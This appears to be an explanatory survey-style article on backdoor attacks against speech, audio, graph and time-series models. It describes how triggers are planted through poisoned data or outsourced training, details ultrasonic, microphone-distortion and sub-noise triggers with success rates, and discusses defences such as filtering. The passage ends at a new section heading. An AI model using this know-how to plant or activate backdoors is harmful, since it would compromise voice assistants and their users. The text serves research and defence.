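# Backdoors in speech, audio, graph and time-series models

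## What a backdoor is and how models read sound, graphs and sensor data

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that produces behaviour chosen by an attacker whenever a trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger the model works normally, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, but they also affect models that take in sound, graphs (networks of linked things, such as social accounts or the atoms of a molecule) and time series (readings from sensors or markets over time). The kind of data affects what an attacker can plant and who could notice it.

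Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a US street-sign classifier that identified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts this as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant such a rule by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the examples and change the labels of those examples to the target label. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples altered this way. Training then runs as normal, and the model learns the real task from the untouched examples while learning from the altered ones that the trigger outweighs everything else in the input.

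Gu and colleagues illustrate how one model can learn both tasks by describing two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only detects the sticker, and a final layer lets the second overrule the first. An attacker who supplies only weights (the numbers that training adjusts) cannot add a second network, but training on poisoned data can find weights that make the single network do both jobs.

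Some attackers have no target label. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) attack general-purpose speech models that other developers will later adapt to tasks the attacker cannot foresee. No single label would make sense across all those tasks, so their backdoor aims only to make the answer wrong.

### Adversarial examples are a different problem

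An attacker can fool a model without tampering with its training by using an adversarial example, which is an input with a change, often a tiny one, that exploits a mistake the model already makes. NIST cites Carlini and Wagner, who could take a recording and produce a very similar one that a speech recognizer transcribed as any text they chose. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

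The maker of an adversarial example has to search for a disturbance that works on the model as it stands, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it. The trigger can therefore be an ordinary sound, such as a dog bark. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognize properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially.

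A backdoor also differs from plain data poisoning, which aims to make a model worse. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) distinguishes the two by accuracy on clean inputs, which a backdoor attacker wants to keep high. Crude poisoning tends to get noticed because it lowers the standard performance figures.

### How the attacker gets in

Inserting a backdoor through the training data requires the least from an attacker. Many speech datasets consist of recordings from volunteers, and someone who contributes altered recordings does not need to know which model will later train on them.

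Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control. In the version Gu and colleagues analyse, a customer sends a network design and a dataset to a training service and gets weights back. The customer then checks accuracy on held-out examples, a check that a well-made backdoor is designed to pass. The service can change the data, the training settings or the weights. NIST adds that an attacker might also control the source code of the training software, including third-party libraries.

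Published weights are the third route, and probably the most important one for current speech systems, because so many developers start from a model that someone else has released. The attacker downloads a clean model, plants the backdoor and uploads the result. A developer who uses it will normally fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own task, so the backdoor has to survive that training. It partly survived in the street-sign experiments, where the model, after retraining on Swedish signs, lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present.

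A backdoor attack requires tampering with the model, and the trigger must also reach the model once it is in use. NIST writes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) have since found an exception in *You Are the Trigger*. Their trigger is one person's natural voice, so the victim activates the backdoor by talking.

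### Counting success

Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, trained small networks to recognize ten spoken words from 21,312 short recordings. They set aside a fifth for testing and a fifth of the remainder for validation, leaving about 13,640 for training. Altering 80 of those gives a poisoning rate of 0.59%. In a larger version of the dataset, with thirty words, altering 80 recordings gives a rate of 0.21%.

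Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. On a test set of about 4,262 recordings, the smallest of the image-style networks averaged 90.14% after training with 80 poisoned examples, compared with 90.13% when trained on clean data. An owner who compared the two figures would see no sign of the backdoor.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's result. To measure it, the tester adds the trigger to the test recordings and counts how often the model gives the target label, which in this experiment was "off". If, to use invented figures, it did so for 4,049 of the 4,262 recordings, the attack success rate would be 95%. But if the ten words are equally common, about 426 of the recordings really do contain "off", so a model with no backdoor would already score around 10%. Excluding those recordings lowers the rate to 3,623 of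 3,836, or 94.4%. The correction is small with ten classes, but with two classes a model with no backdoor would score near 50%, so it is worth checking which recordings a published rate includes.

A second control, just as important for sound, is to test the trigger on a clean model. A siren loud enough to drown out the speaker would make any recognizer fail, backdoored or not. Yun and colleagues therefore require a trigger to be "non-destructive", meaning that adding it to the input must leave a clean model's performance largely intact.

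Systems that do more than pick a label need other measures:

- **Word error rate**, for transcription, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence make 20%.
- **Equal error rate**, for speaker verification, comes from a threshold. The system scores how closely a voice matches an enrolled one and accepts scores above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off rejects more genuine users, and lowering it admits more impostors. The equal error rate is the error at the point where the two are equally frequent.

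### From air pressure to numbers

Speech goes through a series of conversions before it reaches a model, and nearly every conversion discards some information, so a trigger works only if it survives all of them.

Sound starts as a wave of changing pressure in the air. In a room, the microphone picks up the direct wave, then weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, along with background noise. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the received sound as h ∗ T(x) + n, where T(x) is the speech with its trigger, n is the noise, and h ∗ stands for adding up all the delayed echoes. In their analysis, this distortion can stop a trigger designed as a computer file from activating the backdoor trained to respond to it. They went on to use the echo itself as a trigger. Because of the distortion, it is useful to separate a digital test, in which the experimenter feeds the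 triggered file straight to the model, from an over-the-air test, in which the sound crosses a room to a microphone.

A trigger is physically realizable if it works when the attacker can change the physical surroundings but cannot edit the recording directly. This is hard to achieve with sound because the attacker does not know what the speaker will say or exactly when, so the trigger has to work over any speech and at any point in the recording.

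A microphone turns sound pressure into voltage. A single microphone does not capture the direction a sound came from or frequencies outside its range, although Koffas and colleagues point out that many ordinary ones have an upper limit between 18 and 22 kHz.

A converter then samples the signal by measuring the voltage at fixed intervals, typically 16,000 times a second (16 kHz) for speech, and rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Capturing a tone takes more than two measurements per cycle, so sampling at 16 kHz can represent only frequencies below 8 kHz. At 44.1 kHz, the rate of a music CD, the limit rises to 22.05 kHz. A tone above the limit shows up as a lower one, an effect called aliasing. For example, a 9 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz produces the same pattern of measurements as a 7 kHz tone. Recording equipment normally prevents this by filtering out everything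 above the limit before sampling.

Software then cuts the samples into short overlapping frames. Koffas and colleagues used the common choice of 25 milliseconds per frame, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, a calculation called the Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency, and the frames in order make up a spectrogram. The spectrogram omits phase (the point each wave had reached in its cycle) and the exact timing of events inside a frame. One second of speech at 16 kHz yields 98 frames of 201 frequency values, or about 19,700 numbers, which is more than the original 16,000 samples because the frames overlap.

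The next step adds up neighbouring frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. With 40 bands, the second of speech shrinks to 3,920 numbers, and small differences in frequency are lost, especially at high frequencies. Taking the logarithm of each number then compresses the gap between loud and quiet. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, which is the input format for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model (*Acoustic features for speech processing*, 2026).

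Older recognizers also apply a discrete cosine transform, because neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together and the statistical models of the time handled that badly. The transform rewrites each frame as a mixture of smooth curves, from broad to finely rippled. The amounts of each curve are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Systems often keep only the first thirteen or so, which leaves 1,274 numbers for the second of speech. The broad curves describe the shape of the mouth and throat well enough to tell one vowel from another, while the discarded fine ripples carry most of the information about pitch.

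These losses limit which triggers an attacker can use. Computing the spectrogram would remove a trigger that differed from normal speech only in phase, and computing the MFCCs might remove a subtle change of pitch. Some models skip these hand-built steps. HuBERT, one of the two speech models that Yun and colleagues attack, learns its own features from the raw samples.

### What people can and cannot hear

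Human hearing runs from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and the upper limit drops with age. A recording sampled at 16 kHz can only contain frequencies up to 8 kHz, so nothing in it is too high-pitched for a person to hear. A recording sampled at 44.1 kHz can contain frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, so a tone between 20 and 22.05 kHz can reach the model without a listener hearing it. Koffas and colleagues put their ultrasonic trigger in this range, and had to convert their 16 kHz speech recordings to 44.1 kHz to include it.

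Below 20 kHz, an attacker can rely on masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one harder to hear. In a textbook example, a listener in a silent room can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 decibels. With a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching must reach 26 decibels for the same listener to hear it, a masking effect of 16 decibels. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, and a loud sound can also hide a quiet one that comes just before or after it.

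Masking occurs in the listener's hearing, while the microphone still records the masked sound. The sound's energy remains in the spectrogram, so a model can respond to something that no one in the room heard. Lossy audio formats such as MP3 save space by dropping detail that masking would hide, so a trigger that depends on masking may be lost when the audio is compressed.

Researchers usually report a trigger's loudness as a signal-to-noise ratio, which here is the power of the speech divided by the power of the trigger. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the trigger, and at 20 decibels a hundred times. The ratio alone does not determine whether a person would notice the trigger, because a faint whistle in a pause can be easier to hear than a stronger rumble under a vowel.

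### Graphs: each node absorbs its neighbours

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a social network, the nodes might be accounts and the links friendships. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers such as an account's age and its posts per day. A graph neural network may classify the whole graph (is this molecule toxic?), a single node (is this account a bot?) or a link (will these two people connect?).

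The network works in rounds. In each round, every node collects the numbers of its neighbours, combines them with its own, often by averaging, and passes the result through learned weights. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round as

h′(v) = σ( W · φ( h(v), {h(u) : u a neighbour of v} ) )

where h(v) is the current list of numbers for node v, φ is the averaging or some other way of combining, W holds the learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function.

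Suppose each node has one feature, and each round only averages a node's value with those of its neighbours. Node A has the value 2, and its two neighbours have 4 and 6, so after one round A's value is (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4. If an attacker first adds a node with the value 20 and links it to A, the result is (2 + 4 + 6 + 20) / 4 = 8, twice as large, even though nobody edited A itself. A second round would spread the change to A's neighbours, and in a network with K rounds, a planted node can affect others up to K links away.

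A trigger in a graph can be a structure as well as a value, such as a few extra nodes, some altered features, or a small subgraph with a distinctive pattern of links. As with speech models, a backdoor can enter through data gathered from the internet, outside training services or models from public repositories.

### Time series: a table cut into windows

A multivariate time series is a table with one row per moment and one column per channel, such as a road sensor, a heart electrode or a share price. A model takes in one window of consecutive rows at a time. In classification, it assigns the window a label, such as "walking" for two seconds of wristband movement data. A backdoor in this kind of model has a target label, as it does for images. In forecasting, the model predicts the next rows. This output has no label, so the attacker aims for a target pattern, which is a particular shape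 in the predicted curve, and the experimenter measures how closely the forecast matches it.

Because windows overlap, a single poisoning rate is hard to define. Suppose sensors report every five minutes and each window covers an hour, or twelve readings. A trigger four readings long lies entirely within nine windows and partly within six more. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) present *BACKTIME*, by their account the first backdoor attack on forecasting of this kind. They assume that the backdoor activates only when the window contains the whole trigger, and they use separate poisoning rates for moments and channels.

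### Who would notice

A listener is the natural judge of whether an audio trigger is stealthy, but software can detect triggers that people can't hear. When Koffas and colleagues played their 21 kHz tone from a laptop, they heard nothing, but a spectrum-display app on a phone picked it up at once. An inaudible trigger also doesn't hide a wrong label in the training data. Anyone who plays a poisoned clip will hear the word "yes" and see the label "off". Some attackers avoid that mismatch by leaving the labels correct, but according to NIST, they typically need more poisoned examples. In many speech systems, nobody listens to the audio at all. People or software downstream get only a transcript, which contains the words but not the speaker's voice, the room's acoustics or background sounds such as a dog barking.

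People can't check a large graph by eye the way they can check a recording by ear. A network of thousands of accounts looks like a tangle when drawn, so defenders use statistics to look for unusual numbers of links, features unlike those of neighbouring nodes, and odd runs of predictions. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed pattern, such as a fully linked cluster, is comparatively easy to find and filter. Domain rules also help in some settings. For example, a chemist would reject a molecule in which a carbon atom has five ordinary bonds, even if the trigger looked statistically normal.

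Lin and colleagues argue that people are also poor judges of time series, because spotting an odd movement in, say, a share price takes specialist knowledge. This seems right for traffic counts but less so for heart traces, which doctors routinely read from a plot. The paper measures stealth with anomaly detectors, programs that flag data unlike the rest. Evading one detector is weaker evidence of stealth than it looks, because another might catch the same trigger, as might a simple rule against temperature readings jumping forty degrees in a second.

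## Tones people cannot hear

Koffas and colleagues used a pure 21 kHz tone as their ultrasonic trigger. They added it to clips from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words, and relabelled the altered clips "off" in the ten-word version of the dataset and "on" in the thirty-word version. With less than 1% of the training clips poisoned, their best triggers worked on almost every test clip.

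The researchers had to convert the clips from 16 to 44.1 kHz to represent the tone, which probably made the backdoor easier to learn. Upsampling adds no new sound, so the converted speech still contains almost nothing above 8 kHz. By the usual mel formula, about ten of the 40 frequency bands used to compute the networks' input lie entirely above that point. Those bands were practically empty in clean clips, so the tone stood out. Speech originally recorded at 44.1 kHz has some energy there, from consonants such as "s" and from background noise, and the experiment does not show how well a network would learn the tone in such recordings.

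### Length, position and splitting

The team trained three networks. Two were convolutional, a type common in image recognition that scans for local patterns, and had about 285,000 and 6 million weights. The third was recurrent, with about 181,000 weights, and read the frames in order while keeping a memory of earlier ones. The team trained each network 15 times in every configuration to reduce the effect of chance.

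The tone lasted between 20 milliseconds and one second, and the attack success rate rose roughly in line with its length. With long tones, 20 poisoned clips achieved a high success rate wherever in the clip the tone fell. But a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip needed about 200 poisoned clips to come close to the maximum success rate in the convolutional networks. That is 0.5% of the thirty-word training set but 1.5% of the ten-word one, so the "less than 1%" in the headline result depends partly on using a longer or better-placed tone.

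For the small convolutional network, the middle of the clip was the worst place for a short tone, presumably because the spoken word is usually there. Splitting the tone into five pieces spread across the clip worked much better. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the number of frames the tone overlaps. With 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, a single 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five frames. Five 4-millisecond pieces overlap about 14 frames in total, although each frame then contains less of the tone. The large network could learn most short tones without splitting, which improved its results only for 20-millisecond tones.

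Clean accuracy barely changed in most configurations. The exception was the large network on thirty words, whose accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.52% on average with 80 poisoned clips. A few bad runs could account for the drop, since the reported spread across runs is 3.6 points.

The attack succeeded less often on the recurrent network than on the convolutional networks, even with up to 160 poisoned clips, twice as many as were used on the convolutional networks. It worked best on the recurrent network with split tones, or with a continuous tone at the end of the clip. Koffas and colleagues attribute the resistance to the network's attention layer, which gives each moment of the clip a weight in the final decision. When they plotted those weights for a model trained with 200 poisoned clips and a 20-millisecond tone, the layer had given the tone no extra weight. The explanation is plausible,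 since a moment with little weight has little influence on the answer. But they did not compare the network with a recurrent network without attention, so the resistance may come from another part of the design.

### The same tone played to a phone

All of those results come from digital tests. To test the attack over the air, the researchers put the small convolutional network, trained with 80 poisoned clips and a one-second tone, into a word-recognition app on a Huawei phone. They played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home-cinema speakers, with the phone beside the source and then 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away. They did this once in silence and once while someone spoke the nine words other than "off".

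The tone activated the backdoor only when nobody was speaking. It reached the phone more quietly than a normal voice at every distance, and speech overpowered it. Success improved when the person spoke softly or held the phone further from their mouth, which fits that explanation. In silence, the laptop worked well only right next to the phone. With the home-cinema speakers, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at distances up to 1 metre and less often at 1.5 metres. Each experiment had only 15 repetitions, so these percentages are rough.

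The two figures, nearly 100% and 80%, are not comparable because the tests measure different things. In the digital test, the model outputs "off" when a person says "yes", while in the phone test, the app outputs "off" when nobody speaks. An attacker who can trigger a command during silence could still do harm, for example by switching off a device in an empty room. But the phone test provides little evidence for the more worrying possibility that an attacker could silently change what a user's spoken commands mean. Koffas and colleagues conclude that stronger equipment would make the attack more effective, which is probably true, but they did not test it.

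At high volume, the researchers could hear a slight click at the start of a poisoned clip, because any tone that starts abruptly contains a brief burst of other frequencies, some of them audible. They thought a listener who was not expecting the click would be unlikely to notice it.

### Why a 16 kHz system blocks the tone

Speech recognizers usually use audio sampled at 16 kHz, so the filter that normally comes before sampling removes everything above 8 kHz, including the 21 kHz tone.

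Without the filter, aliasing turns the tone into a lower one. Measurements at 16 kHz are 1/16,000 of a second apart, and in that time a 21 kHz tone completes 21/16 = 1.3125 cycles. The complete cycle has no effect on the measurements, so only the remaining 0.3125 matters. A 5 kHz tone advances by 5/16 = 0.3125 of a cycle in the same time, so the two tones produce identical measurements. The recording would contain a 5 kHz whistle, which people can hear, and a model trained to respond to energy at 21 kHz would not be expected to react to it.

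Filtering often happens both in the microphone and in the software that lowers the sampling rate. *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) describes typical microphones as sampling at 48 kHz behind a filter that cuts off at 24 kHz, which would let a 21 kHz tone through. The tone then disappears when software converts the recording to 16 kHz, provided that the software filters first and doesn't simply keep every third measurement. In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which reports tests of three devices, an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone already filtered out sound near the ultrasonic range at the microphone stage, while a Redmi Note 12 phone kept it.

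The sampling rate also restricts who could plant this backdoor. Koffas and colleagues describe an attacker who contributes a few poisoned clips to a public dataset, but a dataset of 16 kHz files cannot contain a 21 kHz tone. They acknowledge that if the sampling rate is below about 42 kHz, the attacker would have to alter the whole training set. They argue that the threat is still realistic because public speech services from Google and Microsoft accept higher sampling rates, and because tasks such as sorting music by genre need them. The music example is stronger, because a speech service can accept a 44.1 kHz file and still convert it to 16 kHz before the model receives it.

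### Making the microphone produce the trigger

Ultrasound can get past the filter if the microphone itself turns it into a lower sound. *BackDoor*, whose title refers to a way into microphones rather than into models, explains how. Inside the microphone, the diaphragm (the part that sound moves) and an amplifier both come before the low-pass filter that removes high frequencies. For ordinary sounds the diaphragm and amplifier are close to linear, so the output is a scaled copy of the input S. Above about 25 kHz they distort, and a squared term becomes large enough to matter:

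output ≈ A₁S + A₂S²

Here A₁ is the normal amplification and A₂ is the strength of the distortion. Suppose S consists of two tones, at 40 and 50 kHz. With time t in milliseconds,

S = sin(2π·40t) + sin(2π·50t)

S² = 1 + cos(2π·10t) − ½cos(2π·80t) − cos(2π·90t) − ½cos(2π·100t)

The squared signal contains a constant and tones at 10, 80, 90 and 100 kHz. The filter blocks the three highest tones. The 10 kHz tone, whose frequency is the difference between the two originals, is low enough to pass through, and the converter records it like any other sound. This tone forms inside the microphone, before the filter, and was not present in the air.

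The two tones drift in and out of step 10,000 times a second, so their combined strength rises and falls at that rate. A linear device reproduces only the fast vibrations. Squaring makes every vibration positive, and the filter then smooths them out, leaving the rise and fall in strength.

Roy and colleagues played tones at 45 and 50 kHz to phones, a smartwatch, a camera, hearing aids and a laptop, and found a clear 5 kHz tone in all the recordings. They also played 100 sounds to seven people, who heard none of them. Like microphones, loudspeakers distort ultrasound, so a single speaker playing a complicated ultrasonic signal can leak audible sound, and the team had to divide the signal between speakers to avoid this. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, also from 2017, presented the effect as a way to give voice assistants commands that bystanders can't hear, which requires no backdoor.

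*The Silent Manipulator* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the effect to backdoors in speech recognizers. A survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), classes this as a grey-box attack, meaning the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system. According to *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024), the triggers in the poisoned training clips imitate what a microphone would record when the attacker plays a chosen ultrasonic signal. The model therefore learns to respond to a sound in the normal recording range, which a 16 kHz dataset can contain.

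Neither a person checking the training clips nor a person in the room can hear the 21 kHz tone. When the attack relies on the microphone's distortion, people in the room still hear nothing, but the training clips contain a sound at frequencies within human hearing. Someone who listened carefully to those clips, or to a recording of the attack, might notice it, although a quiet sound under speech is easy to miss.

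Ordinary loudspeakers are built for audible sound, so an attacker needs an ultrasonic speaker to play tones at 40 or 50 kHz. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) add in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* that ultrasound weakens quickly with distance, which limits the attack's range. They set out to make a trigger that any loudspeaker could play and that people would still not hear.

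### A pattern below the noise of the room

One trigger uses the same frequencies as speech, roughly 0 to 8 kHz, but is quieter than the background noise. A model would normally learn to ignore a sound that faint, so the researchers looked for patterns that speech models are unusually sensitive to.

Software can treat a spectrogram as a picture and apply a second Fourier transform across it in both directions. This breaks the picture down into ripples, from broad bands to fine stripes. The frequencies of these ripples describe how rapidly the energy changes over time and from one pitch to the next, rather than the pitches themselves.

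In a pilot test, Zhang and colleagues trained a recognizer on ten words, then removed all but the finest 0.5% of the ripples from the test spectrograms. The model recognized 46.1% of the words, compared with 88.9% for the complete spectrograms and 10% for guessing. Removing the ripples reduced the sound's peak amplitude from 0.362 to 0.031. Speech models can evidently use detail that contributes very little to loudness.

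To find the most useful ripples, the researchers trained a clean model of their own and disturbed its input with one ripple at a time, always at the same strength. For each ripple, they measured how far the model's raw scores moved. Slightly simplified, the sensitivity to ripple U is

H(U) = average over clips of ‖ Z(M) − Z(M ± vU) ‖

where M is the clip's spectrogram, v is the strength of the disturbance, Z gives the model's scores for all the possible answers and the double bars measure the size of the change. Mapping H over all ripples shows where a small change in the input has a large effect. The trigger combines the ripples with the highest values, and the attackers then turn it down until they judge it inaudible.

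The attacker can choose the ripples without the victim's model, because models trained on the same data tend to rely on similar features. When the researchers chose ripples with one model and attacked a different one, the attack succeeded at least 93.09% of the time for word recognition and at least 82.19% of the time for speaker recognition.

The attackers repeat the trigger continuously and shift it by a random amount in each poisoned clip so that it works wherever the speech begins. They also run the trigger through simulated room echoes during training, so the model learns the version a microphone would receive.

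In digital tests on six models with 5% poisoning, every attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.72 percentage points. These figures cover both an attacker who only poisons data and one who runs the training and can adjust the trigger and the model together. The 5% rate is much higher than the 0.59% in the 21 kHz experiment, although Zhang and colleagues say that about 2% can be enough.

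The over-the-air result is 81.0%, which matches the average of 30 tests of two rather different kinds. In some, the researchers mixed the trigger into recorded speech and played both through one loudspeaker. In others, three volunteers spoke while a loudspeaker played the trigger separately, which is much closer to a real attack. Averaging the published results over rooms, distances and speakers gives:

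| Over-the-air test | Attacker's access | Without simulated echoes in training | With simulated echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger mixed into recorded speech | Data only | 44.7% | 86.6% |
| Trigger mixed into recorded speech | Runs the training | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| Trigger played beside a live speaker | Data only | 38.0% | 68.2% |
| Trigger played beside a live speaker | Runs the training | 42.3% | 74.4% |

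The attack therefore works about 70% of the time on live speech, not 81%. That is still far stronger than the phone test with the 21 kHz tone, which failed once someone spoke normally. With white noise at 55 decibels and an attacker who ran the training, the attack still succeeded 63% to 67% of the time with live speakers. All the live tests took place in one office, at distances of 1 and 2 metres, and all the over-the-air tests used one fairly simple word recognizer.

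The claim that the trigger is "completely inaudible" has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues infer it from a signal-to-noise ratio that, unusually, compares the trigger with the room noise. The ratio was −3.54 decibels for the data-only attack, meaning the trigger had about 44% of the noise's power, and −7.71 decibels, or about 17%, for the attacker who runs the training. But people can hear a sound that has less total power than the noise around it if the sound is concentrated at frequencies where the noise is weak. The researchers say they designed the trigger to avoid this by staying below the noise at every frequency. An overall ratio can't confirm that they succeeded, though a listening test could. The margin also depends on the room. They tested with air conditioners, computers or a refrigerator running, at noise levels of 37 to 41 decibels. In a room 5 decibels quieter, the data-only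 attack's trigger would have more power than the noise.

### What filtering and resampling can remove

A low-pass filter is a nearly complete defense against the 21 kHz tone. Koffas and colleagues suggest one themselves but did not test it. Resampling to 16 kHz has the same effect when done properly, and it would not have removed any speech in their experiment, since the speech had no content above 8 kHz. A music classifier, however, would lose useful information. Koffas and colleagues also worry about the extra computing on small devices, but many speech systems already resample.

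Filtering only the live input keeps the tone from reaching the model but leaves the backdoor in place, so the protection lasts only until someone removes or bypasses the filter. Filtering the training clips as well prevents the backdoor from forming, because the 80 poisoned clips would then be ordinary recordings with wrong labels and no tone for the model to associate with those labels.

Zhang and colleagues go further and write that ultrasonic triggers of this kind cannot work in physical attacks because they can't pass a low-pass filter. The Huawei test is a counterexample, but the claim holds for systems that use such a filter, which probably include most speech recognizers.

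The same filter does little against a trigger that the microphone creates, because the difference tone is already at a frequency the system is supposed to record when the signal reaches the filter. Resampling to 16 kHz would remove the 10 kHz tone in the worked example, but an attacker can space the ultrasonic tones more closely, and the 5 kHz tone that Roy and colleagues recorded on every device would survive. A defence has to act before the amplifier, by keeping ultrasound away from the diaphragm, or look for signs of ultrasound in some other way. An extra microphone that records ultrasound could detect the original tones directly. *Selected Publications*, a list kept by a researcher who co-wrote *The Silent Manipulator*, includes two other approaches from overlapping teams. One compares how sound weakens across several microphones on a device, and the other is software for devices already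 in use. Both target inaudible voice commands, which reach the recording in the same way as these triggers.

An 8 kHz filter does not help against the pattern below the room noise, because the trigger lies in the band that the recognizer needs. A lower cut-off, such as the 4 kHz limit of old telephone lines, would remove part of the pattern, but also much of what distinguishes "s" from "f". According to *GDBack* (2026), filtering, resampling, coarser rounding and compression can all disrupt audio triggers in general, but they can also make normal recognition worse.

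Zhang and colleagues did not report results for low-pass filtering or resampling. In their tests, rounding each measurement to 8 bits instead of 16 lowered the attack success rate only from 98.94% to 98.07%. With a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of its neighbours, the rate stayed at 96.75% or higher. Both tests used digital files from a dataset sampled at 48 kHz, so they don't show whether the defences would work better on a trigger already weakened by crossing a room. In the fine-pruning example they give, no amount of pruning removed the backdoor without noticeably reducing clean accuracy.

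They consider two other defences more promising, neither of which depends on hearing or filtering the trigger. The first is a majority vote among models trained on different datasets, since an attacker would find it hard to poison most of them. The second looks for wrong labels by grouping training clips by their acoustic features. A poisoned recording of "up" should fall among the other recordings of that word, where its label stands out. This check would apply equally to the 21 kHz tone and to the trigger from the microphone, as long as the attacker has changed the labels.

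## Everyday sounds played in the background

An attacker who edits training files can put the trigger at an exact position, such as the first half-second of every clip. When the sound is played in a room, the attacker cannot know when someone will start speaking, so the trigger might come before, during or after the speech. A model trained with the trigger only at the start of clips may not respond to it elsewhere. A practical attack therefore needs a position-independent trigger, which works anywhere in the recording.

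Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used audible triggers (rain, a whistle and a bird call) on the theory that people hear such sounds and ignore them. With 5% of the Speech Commands clips poisoned, each sound activated the backdoor in at least 96% of test clips. They also tried an inaudible 21 kHz tone, which worked on 14.6% of clips in one network and 2.5% in another, because a clip sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain it. The test was easy for the everyday sounds, though, because they either filled the one-second clip or began at its start, so their timing did not vary.

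*FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) retested the whistle at half a second long. It worked 36.2% of the time when every poisoned training clip had it in the same place, and 56.7% when its position varied from clip to clip. The gap closed as the whistle approached the length of the clip, because a whistle as long as the clip fits in only one position. Both rates are low partly because *FlowMur* kept the labels of the poisoned clips correct, which makes a backdoor harder to plant.

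### Training the sound and the model together

In *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train the trigger's waveform and the model's weights together. They insert the trigger at a random point in the speech, and according to Bartolini and colleagues, this point changes on each pass through the training data. The model therefore has to learn the trigger's sound rather than its position. Shi and colleagues also shape the waveform to resemble a background noise, such as footsteps or an engine, and simulate the distortion that a sound picks up between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

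The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on average, in both digital and over-the-air tests, against models that recognize spoken commands and models that recognize speakers. Zhang and colleagues' trigger, a pattern quieter than the room noise, worked about 70% of the time with live speakers. Making the trigger audible seems to make the attack much more reliable, although the two experiments are not a controlled comparison.

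However, the attacker must control the training, because the attack adjusts the model's weights and the trigger together. It therefore suits a dishonest training service much better than someone who slips a few recordings into a public dataset. Lan and colleagues add that the trigger is audible and that Shi and colleagues never asked listeners whether they would notice it.

### An attacker who can alter only one word's recordings

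FlowMur asks for much less access. Its attacker can alter training clips of the target word, but has no access to the other clips or to the model. To make up for this, the attacker gathers other speech, trains a stand-in model on it and searches for a short, quiet waveform that makes the stand-in answer with the target word. Slightly simplified, the search minimizes

Σ L( f(x + δ(τ) + w), y )

where x is a speech clip, δ(τ) is the trigger starting at moment τ, w is a sample of background noise, f is the stand-in model, y is the target word and L measures how far the model's answer is from y. The sum runs over many clips and many random starting moments, so a waveform that works at only one position does badly.

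The attacker mixes the trigger into clips of the target word without changing their labels. If the target is "yes", a poisoned clip still contains the word "yes" and is labelled "yes", and the model learns to treat the trigger as extra evidence for that label. This avoids one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues favoured, which is to search for clips whose labels don't match their sound.

Lan and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target word's clips. With ten words of similar frequency, that is about 7% of the training set. The attack success rate was 99.8% for English commands and 98.3% for a set of Persian football terms. It stayed above 80% when they poisoned only 10% of the target word's clips.

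They then had six people speak commands in a laboratory while a phone one metre from the microphone played the trigger. The attack worked at least 79% of the time for every speaker. With recordings instead of live voices, the success rate at one metre was above 80% in the laboratory and above 60% in a restaurant, where clean accuracy also fell to around 70%.

The team also ran a listening test, which is rare in this field. They told 20 volunteers about backdoors and asked them to sort clips into clean and suspicious. When the trigger was 30 decibels below the speech, the volunteers called 68% of poisoned clips clean, compared with 78.4% of untouched ones. At 20 decibels below, the share of poisoned clips they called clean fell to 32%. They called under 20% of clips with the whistle clean, the lowest share, and often answered "unsure". A whistle that keeps turning up behind recordings of single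 words is odd, even though people may well ignore one in the street.

The volunteers were in the position of someone checking a dataset, so their answers are weak evidence of how a bystander would react. In the live tests, the phone by default played the trigger at 55 decibels, roughly the level of the voices. A person in the room would have heard it easily, but Lan and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would have found it strange.

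### Sounds that occur on their own

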